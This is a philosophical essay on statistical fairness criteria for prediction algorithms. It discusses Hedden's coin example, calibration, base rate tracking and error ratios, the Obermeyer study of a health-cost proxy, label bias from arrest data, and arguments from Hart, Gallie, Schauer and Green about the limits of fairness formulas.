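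The answer depends on the role a statistic plays. If equal false positive rates defined fairness, any system with equal rates would be fair, whatever else was wrong with it. If equal rates were only necessary for fairness, unequal rates would prove a system unfair, but equal rates would not prove it fair. If unequal rates were only evidence of unfairness, they would give an auditor a reason for suspicion that further facts could remove.

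A decision procedure can satisfy a statistical criterion and still be unfair. A bank that practises redlining can have calibrated scores, and an employer who chooses carelessly in one group can satisfy demographic parity. According to Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, philosophers have so far found few criteria that could be necessary for fairness and none that is sufficient. The dispute is mostly about whether any statistic is necessary, and how much weight the others deserve as evidence.

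### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden tests whether a criterion is necessary for fairness by looking for a plainly fair predictor that violates it. He is concerned with unfairness to people because of the group they belong to. An interviewer who rejects a candidate for poor eye contact may be unfair, but not in this way if eye contact is unrelated to the candidate's group.

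In Hedden's example, each person gets a coin at random and then goes at random into room A or room B. The coins are biased, and each has a label that gives its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's risk score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method can be expected to do better. Suppose the coins then land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest:

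| | People | Score | Prediction | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room A | 12 | 0.75 | Heads | 9 | 3 |
| Room A | 8 | 0.125 | Tails | 1 | 7 |
| Room B | 10 | 0.6 | Heads | 6 | 4 |
| Room B | 10 | 0.4 | Tails | 4 | 6 |

Half the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal and the impossibility theorems do not apply. The scores are calibrated in both rooms. But the predictor violates all ten of the other criteria on Hedden's list, each of which requires one of these figures to be the same in both rooms:

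| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score, people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score, people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are correct | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
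| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The figures differ because most coins in room A are easy to predict and those in room B are close to even. The predictor treats any given coin the same way in either room. Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness. If he is right, neither side in the COMPAS dispute had a decisive statistic, because this predictor violates both equal error rates and equal positive predictive values.

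One could object that the example involves no unfairness only because nobody acts on the predictions. Hedden answers that attaching prizes and penalties to them would not make the predictor unfair to anyone because of their room. He also thinks that a belief may wrong someone even if it leads to no action. For example, at a dinner that the African American historian John Hope Franklin gave at the Cosmos Club in 1995, a woman took him for an employee, handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. On some recent accounts of such cases, her assumption was objectionable apart from what she did.

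### People are not coins

In the coin example, each coin's label describes that coin, whereas COMPAS scores defendants according to what happened to other people who resembled them. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply to Hedden, written with three colleagues, that treats this difference as morally important. Someone whose score depends on other people's conduct may have a complaint that nobody in the coin example has. A statistical criterion could then be necessary for predictions based on group data, even though it is not necessary for reading labels.

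Hedden's argument does not depend on coin flips. In a second version of his example, an algorithm predicts whether real people will reoffend, each person's score equals their own probability of reoffending, and the people are assigned to two rooms at random. The algorithm can again violate the ten criteria without being unfair to anyone because of their room. But this version assumes that each score is right for the individual, and a prediction based on other people's records cannot guarantee that.

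Another reply is that real groups have a history. Hedden accepts that nobody has been oppressed for being in room A, and that the room does not affect which coin someone gets, whereas race affects people's circumstances and how others treat them. He answers that one fair predictor that violates a criterion proves that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. This answers anyone who thinks the criterion is necessary for every predictor and every pair of groups, but it leaves open the narrower claim that equal error rates are necessary when one of the groups has suffered injustice. Hedden's second version allows for past injustice in how people came to have their features, but people are assigned to rooms at random, so that injustice has no connection with the groups he compares.

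Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, raise a similar difficulty for arguments about calibration. They think fairness may require calibration in some cases but not others, so an example in which it seems necessary or unnecessary does not show whether fairness requires it in other cases.

The random rooms also limit what the example can show about evidence. Only one of the about 138 billion ways to divide 40 people into two rooms of 20 puts these particular 20 people in room A. An auditor who found such a division would have good reason to doubt that it was random. With thousands of people, random assignment would make the rooms nearly identical, and all ten gaps would almost disappear. A large gap between two large groups therefore shows that the groups differ systematically, though not that the predictor is the cause.

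Hedden would often look for a remedy outside the predictor. He compares the predictor to a congestion charge, which takes a larger share of income from poor drivers than from rich ones. A city could exempt poor drivers, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut their taxes. Similarly, a government could respond to unequal risk scores with criminal justice reform, reparations or different thresholds for different groups. Where such measures are not feasible, Hedden accepts that there may be good reason to change or abandon even a fair algorithm.

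### Should a score mean the same for everyone?

The coin example does not rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but it does not prove that fairness requires calibration either. Hedden says only that it may, and he offers a separate argument. If a score of 0.7 corresponded to a 70 percent chance of reoffending in one group and 50 percent in another, an official would have to interpret the score differently depending on the person's group. This seems to Hedden to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

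Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, explains how this affects decisions. Suppose a court detains everyone who scores at least 0.5, but a score of 0.5 means a 50 percent risk for men and a 30 percent risk for women. The court then detains women at a lower risk than men, just as if it had openly set a lower risk threshold for women.

Calibration can require a predictor to use group membership. In another of Hedden's examples, the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for room A and 0.3 for room B. Someone who thinks that fairness requires calibration and forbids using group membership has to give up one of the two requirements. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration.

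Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, objects that calibration and predictive parity concern what an official should believe, while fairness is usually about what to do. Her example is a mother who found a live bat in her house. The doctor thought it very unlikely that her baby had rabies, but recommended treatment anyway because untreated rabies is fatal. The right decision depended more on how bad a mistake would be than on the exact probability.

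Hellman also describes an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Whether this is unfair to men depends on whether their grades tend to be too low, too high or wrong equally often in both directions. If some badly prepared men get high grades, well-prepared men can no longer stand out. But an employer who sees only the grades cannot tell which belong to men, so well-prepared women cannot stand out either. Hellman therefore thinks unequal accuracy alone does not settle whether one sex has been treated unfairly.

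Calibration still matters under her distinction between belief and action, because decisions depend on probabilities as well as costs. In the court with a threshold of 0.5, women could complain about what the court did, which would result from a false belief about their risk. The exam shows that an auditor needs to know the direction of the error.

### One person, many groups

Hu's objection to the argument from meaning is that everyone belongs to many groups. In her example, an algorithm scores people on a scale where 8 is supposed to mean an 80 percent chance of the outcome. The table shows how many people with a score of 8 actually have the outcome. Each of the eight cells contains the same number of people.

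| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

At this score, the algorithm is calibrated by race and age, because 80 percent of Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds have the outcome. It is not calibrated by sex, because 92.5 percent of men and 67.5 percent of women have the outcome.

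Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her chance of the outcome seems to be 80 percent based on her race alone or her age alone, 67.5 percent based on her sex alone, and 70 percent based on all three. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such figures the reference class problem. Calibration by race shows that Emily's 8 means the same as a Black man's 8 only if race is the right way to group them both. The coin example avoids this problem because the label gives each person's true chance, so no further fact about the person could change the prediction.

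Developers can calibrate scores in many overlapping groups at once, a method known as multicalibration. Hu replies that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, because for any other predictor, one can form a group from the people it got wrong. For example, among people who scored 0.7 and did not reoffend, the reoffending rate is zero, so 0.7 is too high. This point is less troubling than the case of Emily, because no official could identify that group in advance. But officials usually know a person's age, sex and race, and often much else that might change the estimate.

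Hu adds that anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up that group's rate directly and would not need calibration to interpret the score. The argument from meaning therefore works only for someone who knows that the scores are calibrated in the right groups but has no general method for finding those groups.

Hu considers the weaker claim that calibration guarantees that scores mean the same thing across groups on average, and finds that this gives the individual little reassurance. Knowing that 80 percent of white people who score 8 have the outcome does not help Emily if the algorithm overstates the risk of young white women. Hu also worries that judging people as average members of a group overlooks those who are worst off within it.

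These arguments weaken the case that fairness to individuals requires calibration, but they do less to undermine calibration as evidence. The gap between 92.5 and 67.5 percent in Hu's table shows that an official who treats everyone who scores 8 alike will, on average, overestimate women's risk relative to men's. Someone can correct that error without knowing Emily's true probability. Hu says her objection may not persuade people who use calibration as a diagnostic or who care about fairness to groups.

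In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that lack of calibration does not entail unfair bias in hiring. Suppose a manager rates candidates as "promising" after an interview, and 80 percent of the promising candidates from one region do well in the job, compared with 70 percent of those from another. Most people would not conclude from this alone that the manager was unfairly biased. Lippert-Rasmussen sees little reason to apply a different standard to algorithms.

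The comparison also permits the opposite conclusion. The subtitle of his later article, *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), asks whether we should revise our view of ordinary decisions in light of our view of algorithms. Perhaps people tolerate miscalibrated managers because nobody records enough of their judgements to reveal the pattern. A company that discovered such a pattern and could easily correct it would have less excuse. Failing to correct the known error would then be unfair, but it would not follow that every miscalibrated judgement is unfair.

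### Base rate tracking

Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking, the weaker alternative to calibration that compares only each group's average score with its base rate. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, he considers it at least a necessary condition of fairness. The rationale is that a difference in how an algorithm treats two groups must reflect a real difference between them. A lender should not score Black applicants as much riskier on average than white applicants if they default at nearly the same rate.

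Hu discusses an example that Eva uses to argue that fairness does not require calibration. An insurer scores drivers by their credit rating alone, and the four groups are of equal size:

| | Accident rate | Risk score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

The scores are not calibrated by age. Old drivers are safer than young drivers among those with a score of 5 percent, and more dangerous among those with a score of 10 percent. But both groups have the same average accident rate, 3.75 percent, and the same average score, 7.5 percent. Eva thinks the algorithm is fair to both groups because the two errors cancel out.

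Hu doubts this. An old driver with good credit gets the same score as a young driver who has more accidents, and lenient scores for old drivers with bad credit do little to make up for that. Young drivers also have a complaint, because the insurer divides them by a credit rating that has nothing to do with their accidents. Hu also thinks base rate tracking has the same problem as calibration, because the average for someone's race may not be the right estimate for that person.

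The coin example does not help us choose between calibration and Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, because the coins satisfy both. Base rate tracking is not among Hedden's eleven criteria, but any calibrated score satisfies it. In the coin example, the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the intuition behind this criterion with the example of airport security. Airports scan everyone's bags, although some travellers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and many people consider this fair. The example shows that it can be fair to treat different risks alike. It is weaker as an objection to a criterion for scores, because screeners can treat everyone alike without believing that everyone poses the same risk.

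Stewart and colleagues proved that base rate tracking also conflicts with equalized odds. Eva had suggested comparing ratios instead of differences, so that the average score divided by the base rate is the same in each group. In Stewart and colleagues' six-person example, average scores of 5/6 and 1/2 for groups with base rates of 2/3 and 1/3 satisfy the original version but not the ratio version, because the ratios are 1.25 and 1.5. They proved that the ratio version conflicts with equalized odds too. Anyone who considers either version necessary for fairness must therefore deny that equalized odds is necessary.

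Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, have since found a condition called Spanning that is weaker than calibration, follows from it, and is compatible with equalized odds in non-trivial cases. This compatibility is useful only if Spanning still captures something that fairness requires.

### The costs of error

To assess ProPublica's complaint about unequal error rates, one needs to know how the decision-maker weighed the two kinds of error.

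Suppose that a wrong flag costs a and a missed case costs b. If a person's risk is r, flagging them has an expected cost of (1 − r) × a, and not flagging them has an expected cost of r × b. Flagging is the better choice when

r > a / (a + b)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong flag is ten times as bad as a missed one, it is 10/11, or about 0.91. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone used that ratio when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Hellman gives the example of a juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill. The juror should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, where the two errors are about equally bad.

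On this view, a decision-maker who applies the same threshold to accurate estimates of risk gives each error the same weight in both groups. Long argues that people then have no complaint based on unequal false positive rates. He gives the example of a teacher who marks two sections of a course by the same standard. If one section has more borderline papers, more of its students may get the wrong grade. Those students have no reason to prefer the other section, because the same paper would get the same mark there. A student with a wrong grade can still complain about the mistake, but can't complain that being in that section made it more likely.

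The argument works well for course sections and Hedden's rooms, because students can change sections and keep the same paper. It is less convincing for race. A defendant who had grown up as a member of another race might have had a different record, or the police might have recorded the same conduct differently. The defendant might therefore have a reason to prefer being of another race, even if a student has no reason to prefer another section.

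Hellman considers error rates more significant. She proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups, which she calls error ratio parity. In ProPublica's figures, the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as if someone had decided that missing a dangerous person was worse if the person was Black and wrongly flagging a harmless person was worse if the person was white.

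Hellman acknowledges that this appearance can mislead. A fair court using the same standard of proof would make a different mix of errors if police arrested the first 100 people they met in the street than if they arrested only people they had strong reason to suspect. In Hedden's example, the ratio is 3 in one room and 1 in the other, although the threshold is the same. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself.

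Babic and Johnson King reach a similar position, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They think fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group, and they treat a difference in the error ratio as prima facie evidence of unequal care. Like Long's view, theirs is about whether someone weighs the same harm equally for everyone. If an auditor can see the thresholds and check that the scores are accurate, the thresholds and scores are better evidence of that weighting than the error ratio. The ratio is most useful when the vendor keeps the thresholds secret.

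Equal care does not always require equal thresholds either. Suppose that wrongly detaining someone is usually as bad as wrongly releasing someone, but twice as bad for people who would lose their job and home. The formula gives a threshold of 0.5 for most people and 0.67 for them. Using 0.5 for everyone would ignore the extra harm to them. Error rates do not determine whether it would be acceptable to set such thresholds by group.

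### Prior injustice

A court can weigh errors equally and still add to an earlier wrong. Hellman imagines a parole board that correctly finds that prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. If the board keeps them in prison longer for that reason, it uses an injustice they suffered to justify a further disadvantage, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. Calibrated scores do not prevent this, since the abuse does help predict reoffending.

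Hellman thinks that when the group with the worse error ratio has suffered discrimination, officials have two reasons to investigate further. The data may be wrong, for example because arrests partly reflect where police patrol. Or the data may be right, but the difference in base rates may result from earlier injustice. Officials would have some reason to check for both problems even without a gap in error ratios. But Hellman argues that the gap shows how much is at stake for the people scored, and so justifies spending more on better data and hesitating before using the scores.

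The legal scholar Aziz Huq would judge a crime-prediction tool by its overall effect on a racial minority, including the members it helps protect from crime. Hellman responds with the example of an exam that too often gives well-prepared men low grades. Unskilled men who never took the exam might benefit, because they would face less competition for jobs, but that would not make the exam fair to the men who took it. Hellman's argument is persuasive about fairness between the people scored, but it does not show that officials should ignore potential victims when they decide whether to use the tool.

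Lazar and Stone, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, include history in their test of fairness. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and someone could improve it for the disadvantaged group without unreasonably worsening predictions for the advantaged group. They find using such a model especially troubling when earlier injustice explains why it works less well for the disadvantaged group.

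Hedden's example does not count against this view. Predictions for room B are wrong twice as often as those for room A, but the people in room B are not disadvantaged and nobody could predict their coins better. A lender that could get better data about a disadvantaged minority at little cost, but does not, would fail the view's test. Unequal accuracy is one part of the view's condition for unfairness. An auditor could measure that part from the outcomes, but would also have to find out whether better predictions were possible and judge how much loss to the other group would be unreasonable.

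### Comparing matched pairs

If a gap between groups is only evidence, auditors need a way to tell which gaps to take seriously. Fabian Beigang suggested one in *Reconciling Algorithmic Fairness Criteria* (2023), which Hu lists among the attempts to reconcile criteria that seem to conflict. Beigang proposes matching each person in one group with someone in the other who is similar in the ways relevant to the outcome, then applying the fairness criteria only to the matched pairs.

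Suppose that 80 percent of people with a long criminal record reoffend and 20 percent of those with a short one, in both groups, and that a system flags everyone with a long record. Group A has 60 people with long records and 40 with short ones. Group B has 20 and 80. An auditor can then form 20 pairs with long records and 40 pairs with short ones. If the people in each pair are typical of those with the same record, the figures are:

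| | All of A | All of B | Matched people, either group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 56% | 32% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 27% | 6% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 14% | 50% | 33% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Equalized odds and predictive parity both hold among the matched people, which is possible because matching has made the base rates equal in the sample. The impossibility theorems still apply to the whole groups.

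Matching can still reveal problems. If only half the people in group B with long records reoffended, the positive predictive value among matched people would be 80 percent in A and 50 percent in B. The auditor would then know that a long record is weaker evidence of future reoffending in group B, and that the system does not account for this. That is a more serious reason for suspicion than the original gap in false positive rates, which could arise just because the groups had different records.

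The result depends on what the auditor uses to match people. If police stop members of group A more often, some people in A will have longer records than people in B who did the same things. Matching people by their records then treats the effect of policing as a relevant difference between the groups. To avoid this, the auditor would have to match people by what they actually did, and there may be no reliable record of that.

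## Moral questions that formulas and rules leave open

A fairness formula uses counts of outcomes in groups, so someone must first choose the outcomes and the groups. That choice can reverse the result. At one American hospital, an algorithm's risk scores were calibrated across racial groups for patients' medical costs, but not for their illnesses.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied the scores an algorithm gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a hospital. The hospital used the scores to choose patients with complex needs for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. It automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost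 in the coming year, without using race, on the assumption that the costliest patients needed the most help.

The scores predicted costs about equally accurately for both groups. Among patients with the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

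The two findings are compatible because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were. All the patients had insurance, but insured people may still lack transport or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also mention distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes to Black patients. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

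They also trained three new algorithms in the same way, changing only the outcome. "Avoidable costs" are those of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3 percent:

| Outcome predicted | Black patients | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic illnesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
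| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

There are reasons to predict each outcome. Predicting costs makes sense if a programme is meant partly to save money. But such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, which is a reason to predict avoidable costs, and someone who thinks the sickest people have the strongest claim to help would predict illness. Counting illnesses also involves value judgements. A simple count gives mild and severe conditions the same weight and misses undiagnosed ones. The sickest patients also may not be the ones the programme would help most.

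*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that cost would have passed conventional tests of validity, because it is reliable and predicts the use of care well. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that used the records of 1,024 patients to identify the least biased of the three outcomes above. Software can help to compare candidate outcomes, but someone still has to list them and decide that the programme is for people in need.

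Once people agree on what an algorithm should predict, changing the predicted outcome can greatly reduce a disparity. The manufacturer of a health care algorithm that predicted cost repeated Obermeyer and colleagues' analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758, without an added fairness constraint.

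### Arrests as a stand-in for crimes

Nobody can check a reoffending score in this way, because developers have only arrests as a proxy for crimes. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that with such a proxy, more data can make the predictions worse.

Two hypothetical people each have two past arrests. Police make an arrest for half of all offences where the first person lives, but for only a fifth where the second lives. The arrests therefore suggest that the first person committed about four offences and the second about ten, so the second is more likely to offend again. But police are more likely to arrest the first person for any new offence, so an algorithm that learns from arrests and uses both addresses may give the first person the higher risk score. Without the addresses, it would score them equally, which is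 closer to the truth.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of models, developers should leave out a fact if it is linked to more arrests but fewer crimes among people who are otherwise alike. Whether this applies to neighbourhood depends on how closely neighbourhood is related to real offending, which can't be measured from arrest records. So when the researchers examined 25,918 felony cases from a large American county, they had to simulate the offences under a range of assumptions.

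Even with perfect records of crime, someone would have to decide whether shoplifting counts as much as assault, and how many years a person must go without committing a crime to count as not having reoffended.

### Which groups to compare

Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) note in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* that policymakers or developers usually declare the protected groups in advance. The boundaries of these groups are partly a matter of choice. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues classified anyone who identified as Black as Black, but classified people as white only if they reported no other race or ethnicity. This suited a study of one historically important difference, but as they acknowledge, it could not show how people with more than one racial or ethnic identity fared.

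How finely to divide a group is also a moral question. A lender might approve 60 percent of applicants with a disability and 60 percent of those without. Half of the disabled applicants have a physical disability, and the lender approves 80 percent of them. The other half have a mental illness, and it approves 40 percent of them. The lender satisfies demographic parity if disabled people count as one group, but not if they count as two. The figures alone are not enough to determine whether people with a mental illness have a separate claim to equal treatment. Someone arguing that they do would refer to how employers, landlords and others have treated them.

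Comparisons within a dataset can't reveal burdens that fall on everyone in it. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, observes that employers mostly use automated personality tests to hire for low-paid work in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the software engineers who build the tests. An auditor who compares call-centre applicants by race and sex can't detect this burden, because all of the applicants have to take the test.

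### A lender and an earlier injustice

When an earlier injustice has produced a difference between groups, a decision-maker has to accept the difference, discount it or try to correct it. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of employers whose discrimination against disabled people makes it harder for them to repay loans.

Suppose 1,000 people with a disability and 1,000 without one each ask to borrow $1,000. The lender earns $250 if a borrower repays and loses $1,000 if not, so it breaks even when 80 percent repay. Applicants with a steady job have a 90 percent chance of repaying, and the others have a 60 percent chance. Of the people without a disability, 600 have a steady job. Only 300 of the disabled people do, and discrimination by employers accounts for the whole difference.

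The table compares three rules. When a rule requires more loans to disabled people, the lender picks the extra borrowers at random from those without a steady job.

| Rule | Loans to people without a disability | Loans to disabled people | Expected defaults by disabled people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same cutoff for everyone | 600 | 300 | 30 |
| Equal approval rates | 600 | 600 | 150 |
| Equal approval rates among people who would repay | 600 | 646 | 168 |

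With a single cutoff, the lender refuses 300 disabled applicants who lack a steady job only because employers judged them by their group. People who favour a single cutoff usually say that a lender should judge applicants on their own merits and not by their group, so these refusals result from the kind of judgment they oppose.

Supporters of equal approval rates want to spare disabled people a further disadvantage. The rule gives 300 more of them a loan, but 120 of the 300 are likely to default and end up with debts and a worse credit record. The lender could also comply by cutting its loans to people without a disability from 600 to 300, which would help nobody.

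The last rule in the table is equal opportunity. With the single cutoff, people who would repay have a 69 percent chance of a loan if they have no disability and a 39 percent chance if they have one. Closing the gap takes 346 more loans and leads to even more defaults than equal approval rates do. As Kusner and Loftus point out, the rule also doesn't protect someone who would default only because a prejudiced employer refused to hire her. If people who would repay deserve a loan, it is hard to see why the employer's prejudice should make her less deserving.

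A lender might instead try to undo the injustice by scoring disabled applicants as if employers had treated them fairly. Even if it could identify the 300 who would have had steady jobs, their real chance of repaying would still be 60 percent, because a corrected score doesn't raise their income. 120 of them would probably default on loans meant to make up for discrimination.

A public guarantee or a subsidised interest rate might work better, but then someone has to decide who pays. Narayanan raises this question about Amazon, which in 2016 chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in these neighbourhoods. Narayanan thinks this was unjust because it perpetuated existing inequalities, but asks how far one company is responsible for remedying centuries of injustice. He thinks one can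 write a fairness definition to match almost any answer, and that people should choose between the answers through democratic politics.

The right answer for the lender can also change while every number stays the same. If the second group had less steady work because its members preferred long holidays, few people would think the lender owed them extra loans. If the lender were offering a basic savings account instead of a loan, approval would not put anyone in debt, so the main objection to equal approval rates would disappear. A rule that uses only the counts in the table gives the same answer in all these cases.

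### Why longer rules leave gaps

A rule could include the missing facts, for example by requiring a single cutoff unless discrimination caused the difference between the groups. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained the limits of this approach in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. Law has to work mainly through general rules, because nobody could give every person separate instructions. But general words have doubtful cases as well as clear ones, which Hart called open texture. Pomona College's *Hart on Judicial Interpretation* describes his best-known example, a law against vehicles in the park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but a bicycle or a toy car might not be. Hart thought lawmakers can't settle all such cases beforehand, because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in situations they have never imagined.

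A statistical formula has no open texture, since everyone who starts from the same counts gets the same result. Doubtful cases arise when someone producing the counts has to decide who is "disabled", what counts as "reoffending" or whether discrimination "caused" a difference. A person applying a rule can stop to think about such a case. According to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, Hart considered this an advantage because people can interpret a rule reasonably in situations its writers did not foresee. Automation removes this advantage unless someone reviews the unusual cases.

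People who have to follow rules mechanically also lose the freedom to use their own judgment. Narayanan describes a Facebook moderator, Viana Ferguson, who saw a photo of a white family with a Black child and a caption implying that the child was a pet. Facebook banned dehumanising speech, but apparently had no rule for a picture and caption that were dehumanising only in combination. Ferguson could not persuade her manager to remove the post. Facebook could add such a rule, but it would not cover other kinds of cases that nobody had anticipated.

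An undisputed fact can count differently in different decisions. Blindness is a good reason to refuse someone a driving licence but no reason to refuse them a loan. A low income counts against a loan applicant but in favour of a welfare applicant. Philosophers such as Jonathan Dancy call this view holism about reasons. Hart's account of justice allows for it. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that he combined the fixed instruction to treat like cases alike with "a shifting or varying criterion" for deciding which cases are alike.

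A defender of rules can answer that one deeper rule explains all these examples: only facts relevant to the task should count. That may be true, but people who disagree about the lender disagree about which facts are relevant. Some think the cause of an applicant's low income is relevant to a loan, and others think only the income is.

The disagreement may also lie in the idea of fairness itself. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some concepts give rise to endless but reasonable disputes about their proper use. He imagined a bowling championship without scores or judges, in which the champion is whichever team plays best. One team specialises in speed and another in direction, and each has supporters who think it is the true champion. The supporters are still arguing about the same game, because every team is trying to live up to the same admired example from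 the past. People use an essentially contested concept to praise an achievement that has several parts and can change in unpredictable ways, and they disagree about how to rank those parts.

Social justice was one of Gallie's own examples of a contested concept. On one view it gives people what they merit, and on the other it ensures that everyone who cooperates has what they need for a worthwhile life. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* says that fairness is contested in the same way, and the COMPAS dispute supports this. Researchers soon gave separate names to the two things that ProPublica and Northpointe meant by fairness. This should have ended the argument if it had only been about the word, but people went on arguing about which kind of fairness courts should care about.

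Long disagreement doesn't prove that there is no best answer, since the question may just be hard. Gallie didn't think such disputes were pointless. Evidence can give a wavering supporter of one side good reason to switch, and even firm opponents can see its force. The figures on Black patients' illnesses are evidence of this kind for anyone who thought cost was a fair measure of need.

### What rules are good for

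The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), defended rules while accepting that they sometimes give the wrong result. A rule hardly constrains officials if they may depart from it whenever they think that would better serve its purpose. Requiring them to follow it makes their decisions predictable and limits the damage done by officials with poor judgement. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of automatic speeding fines, which make no exception for a driver rushing to see a sick relative in hospital but also give politicians no special treatment.

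Evidence from hospitals and courts supports this concern about discretion. The doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study could consider a patient's circumstances before enrolling them, yet Black patients made up only 19.2 percent of those enrolled. That share would have been 18.3 percent if the doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if they had picked those with the most predicted illnesses at each score level. In Kentucky, according to research that Narayanan quotes, the introduction of risk scores helped white defendants more than Black defendants. This was because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges.

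A contested concept can also have clear violations. A lender that rejects disabled applicants with steady jobs because it dislikes disabled people breaks all three rules in the table. People who disagree about the hard version of the case can still agree to forbid this version, just as people who disagree about whether a ban on vehicles in the park covers bicycles can agree that it covers cars.

### Beyond the moment of decision

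Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, thinks that the usual definitions of fairness are too narrow. He calls them formal because they cover only whether the decision itself judges everyone by the same standard. A perfectly accurate risk score would satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe, but courts that relied on it would still detain a larger share of Black defendants. In Green's account, past and present discrimination created conditions that put these defendants at higher risk of offending.

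Green's idea of substantive fairness also covers why the groups differ and what happens to people who get a bad score. A government could reduce the difference beforehand, for example by improving access to education and housing. It could also reduce the harm afterwards, by detaining fewer people or by offering support to those with high scores. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for minor offences and non-violent felonies without observing an increase in reoffending. In the lender's case, his approach would mean acting against the employers and making a loan refusal less damaging.

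Green presents this as an escape from the impossibility theorems, but he accepts that no one can satisfy every definition while making decisions about individuals in an unequal society. His reforms would make the groups more alike or the decision less important. Many of them would take years, and judges have to decide about defendants now. Some decisions, such as who receives a scarce organ, will stay important whatever the government does.

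In 2018, Green and Lily Hu accused researchers of treating a statistical measure of fairness as if it were fairness itself. The criticism is justified against anyone who certifies a system based on one number. But a measure can still be useful if people check it against real conditions, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared scores with patients' actual illnesses.

Narayanan objects to the focus on comparing groups. If COMPAS had made the same errors about Black and white defendants, courts would still have used it to detain people for crimes they had not yet committed, and he thinks the state may owe every defendant something better. He cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that even a short time in jail does so much harm that no existing risk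 tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention.

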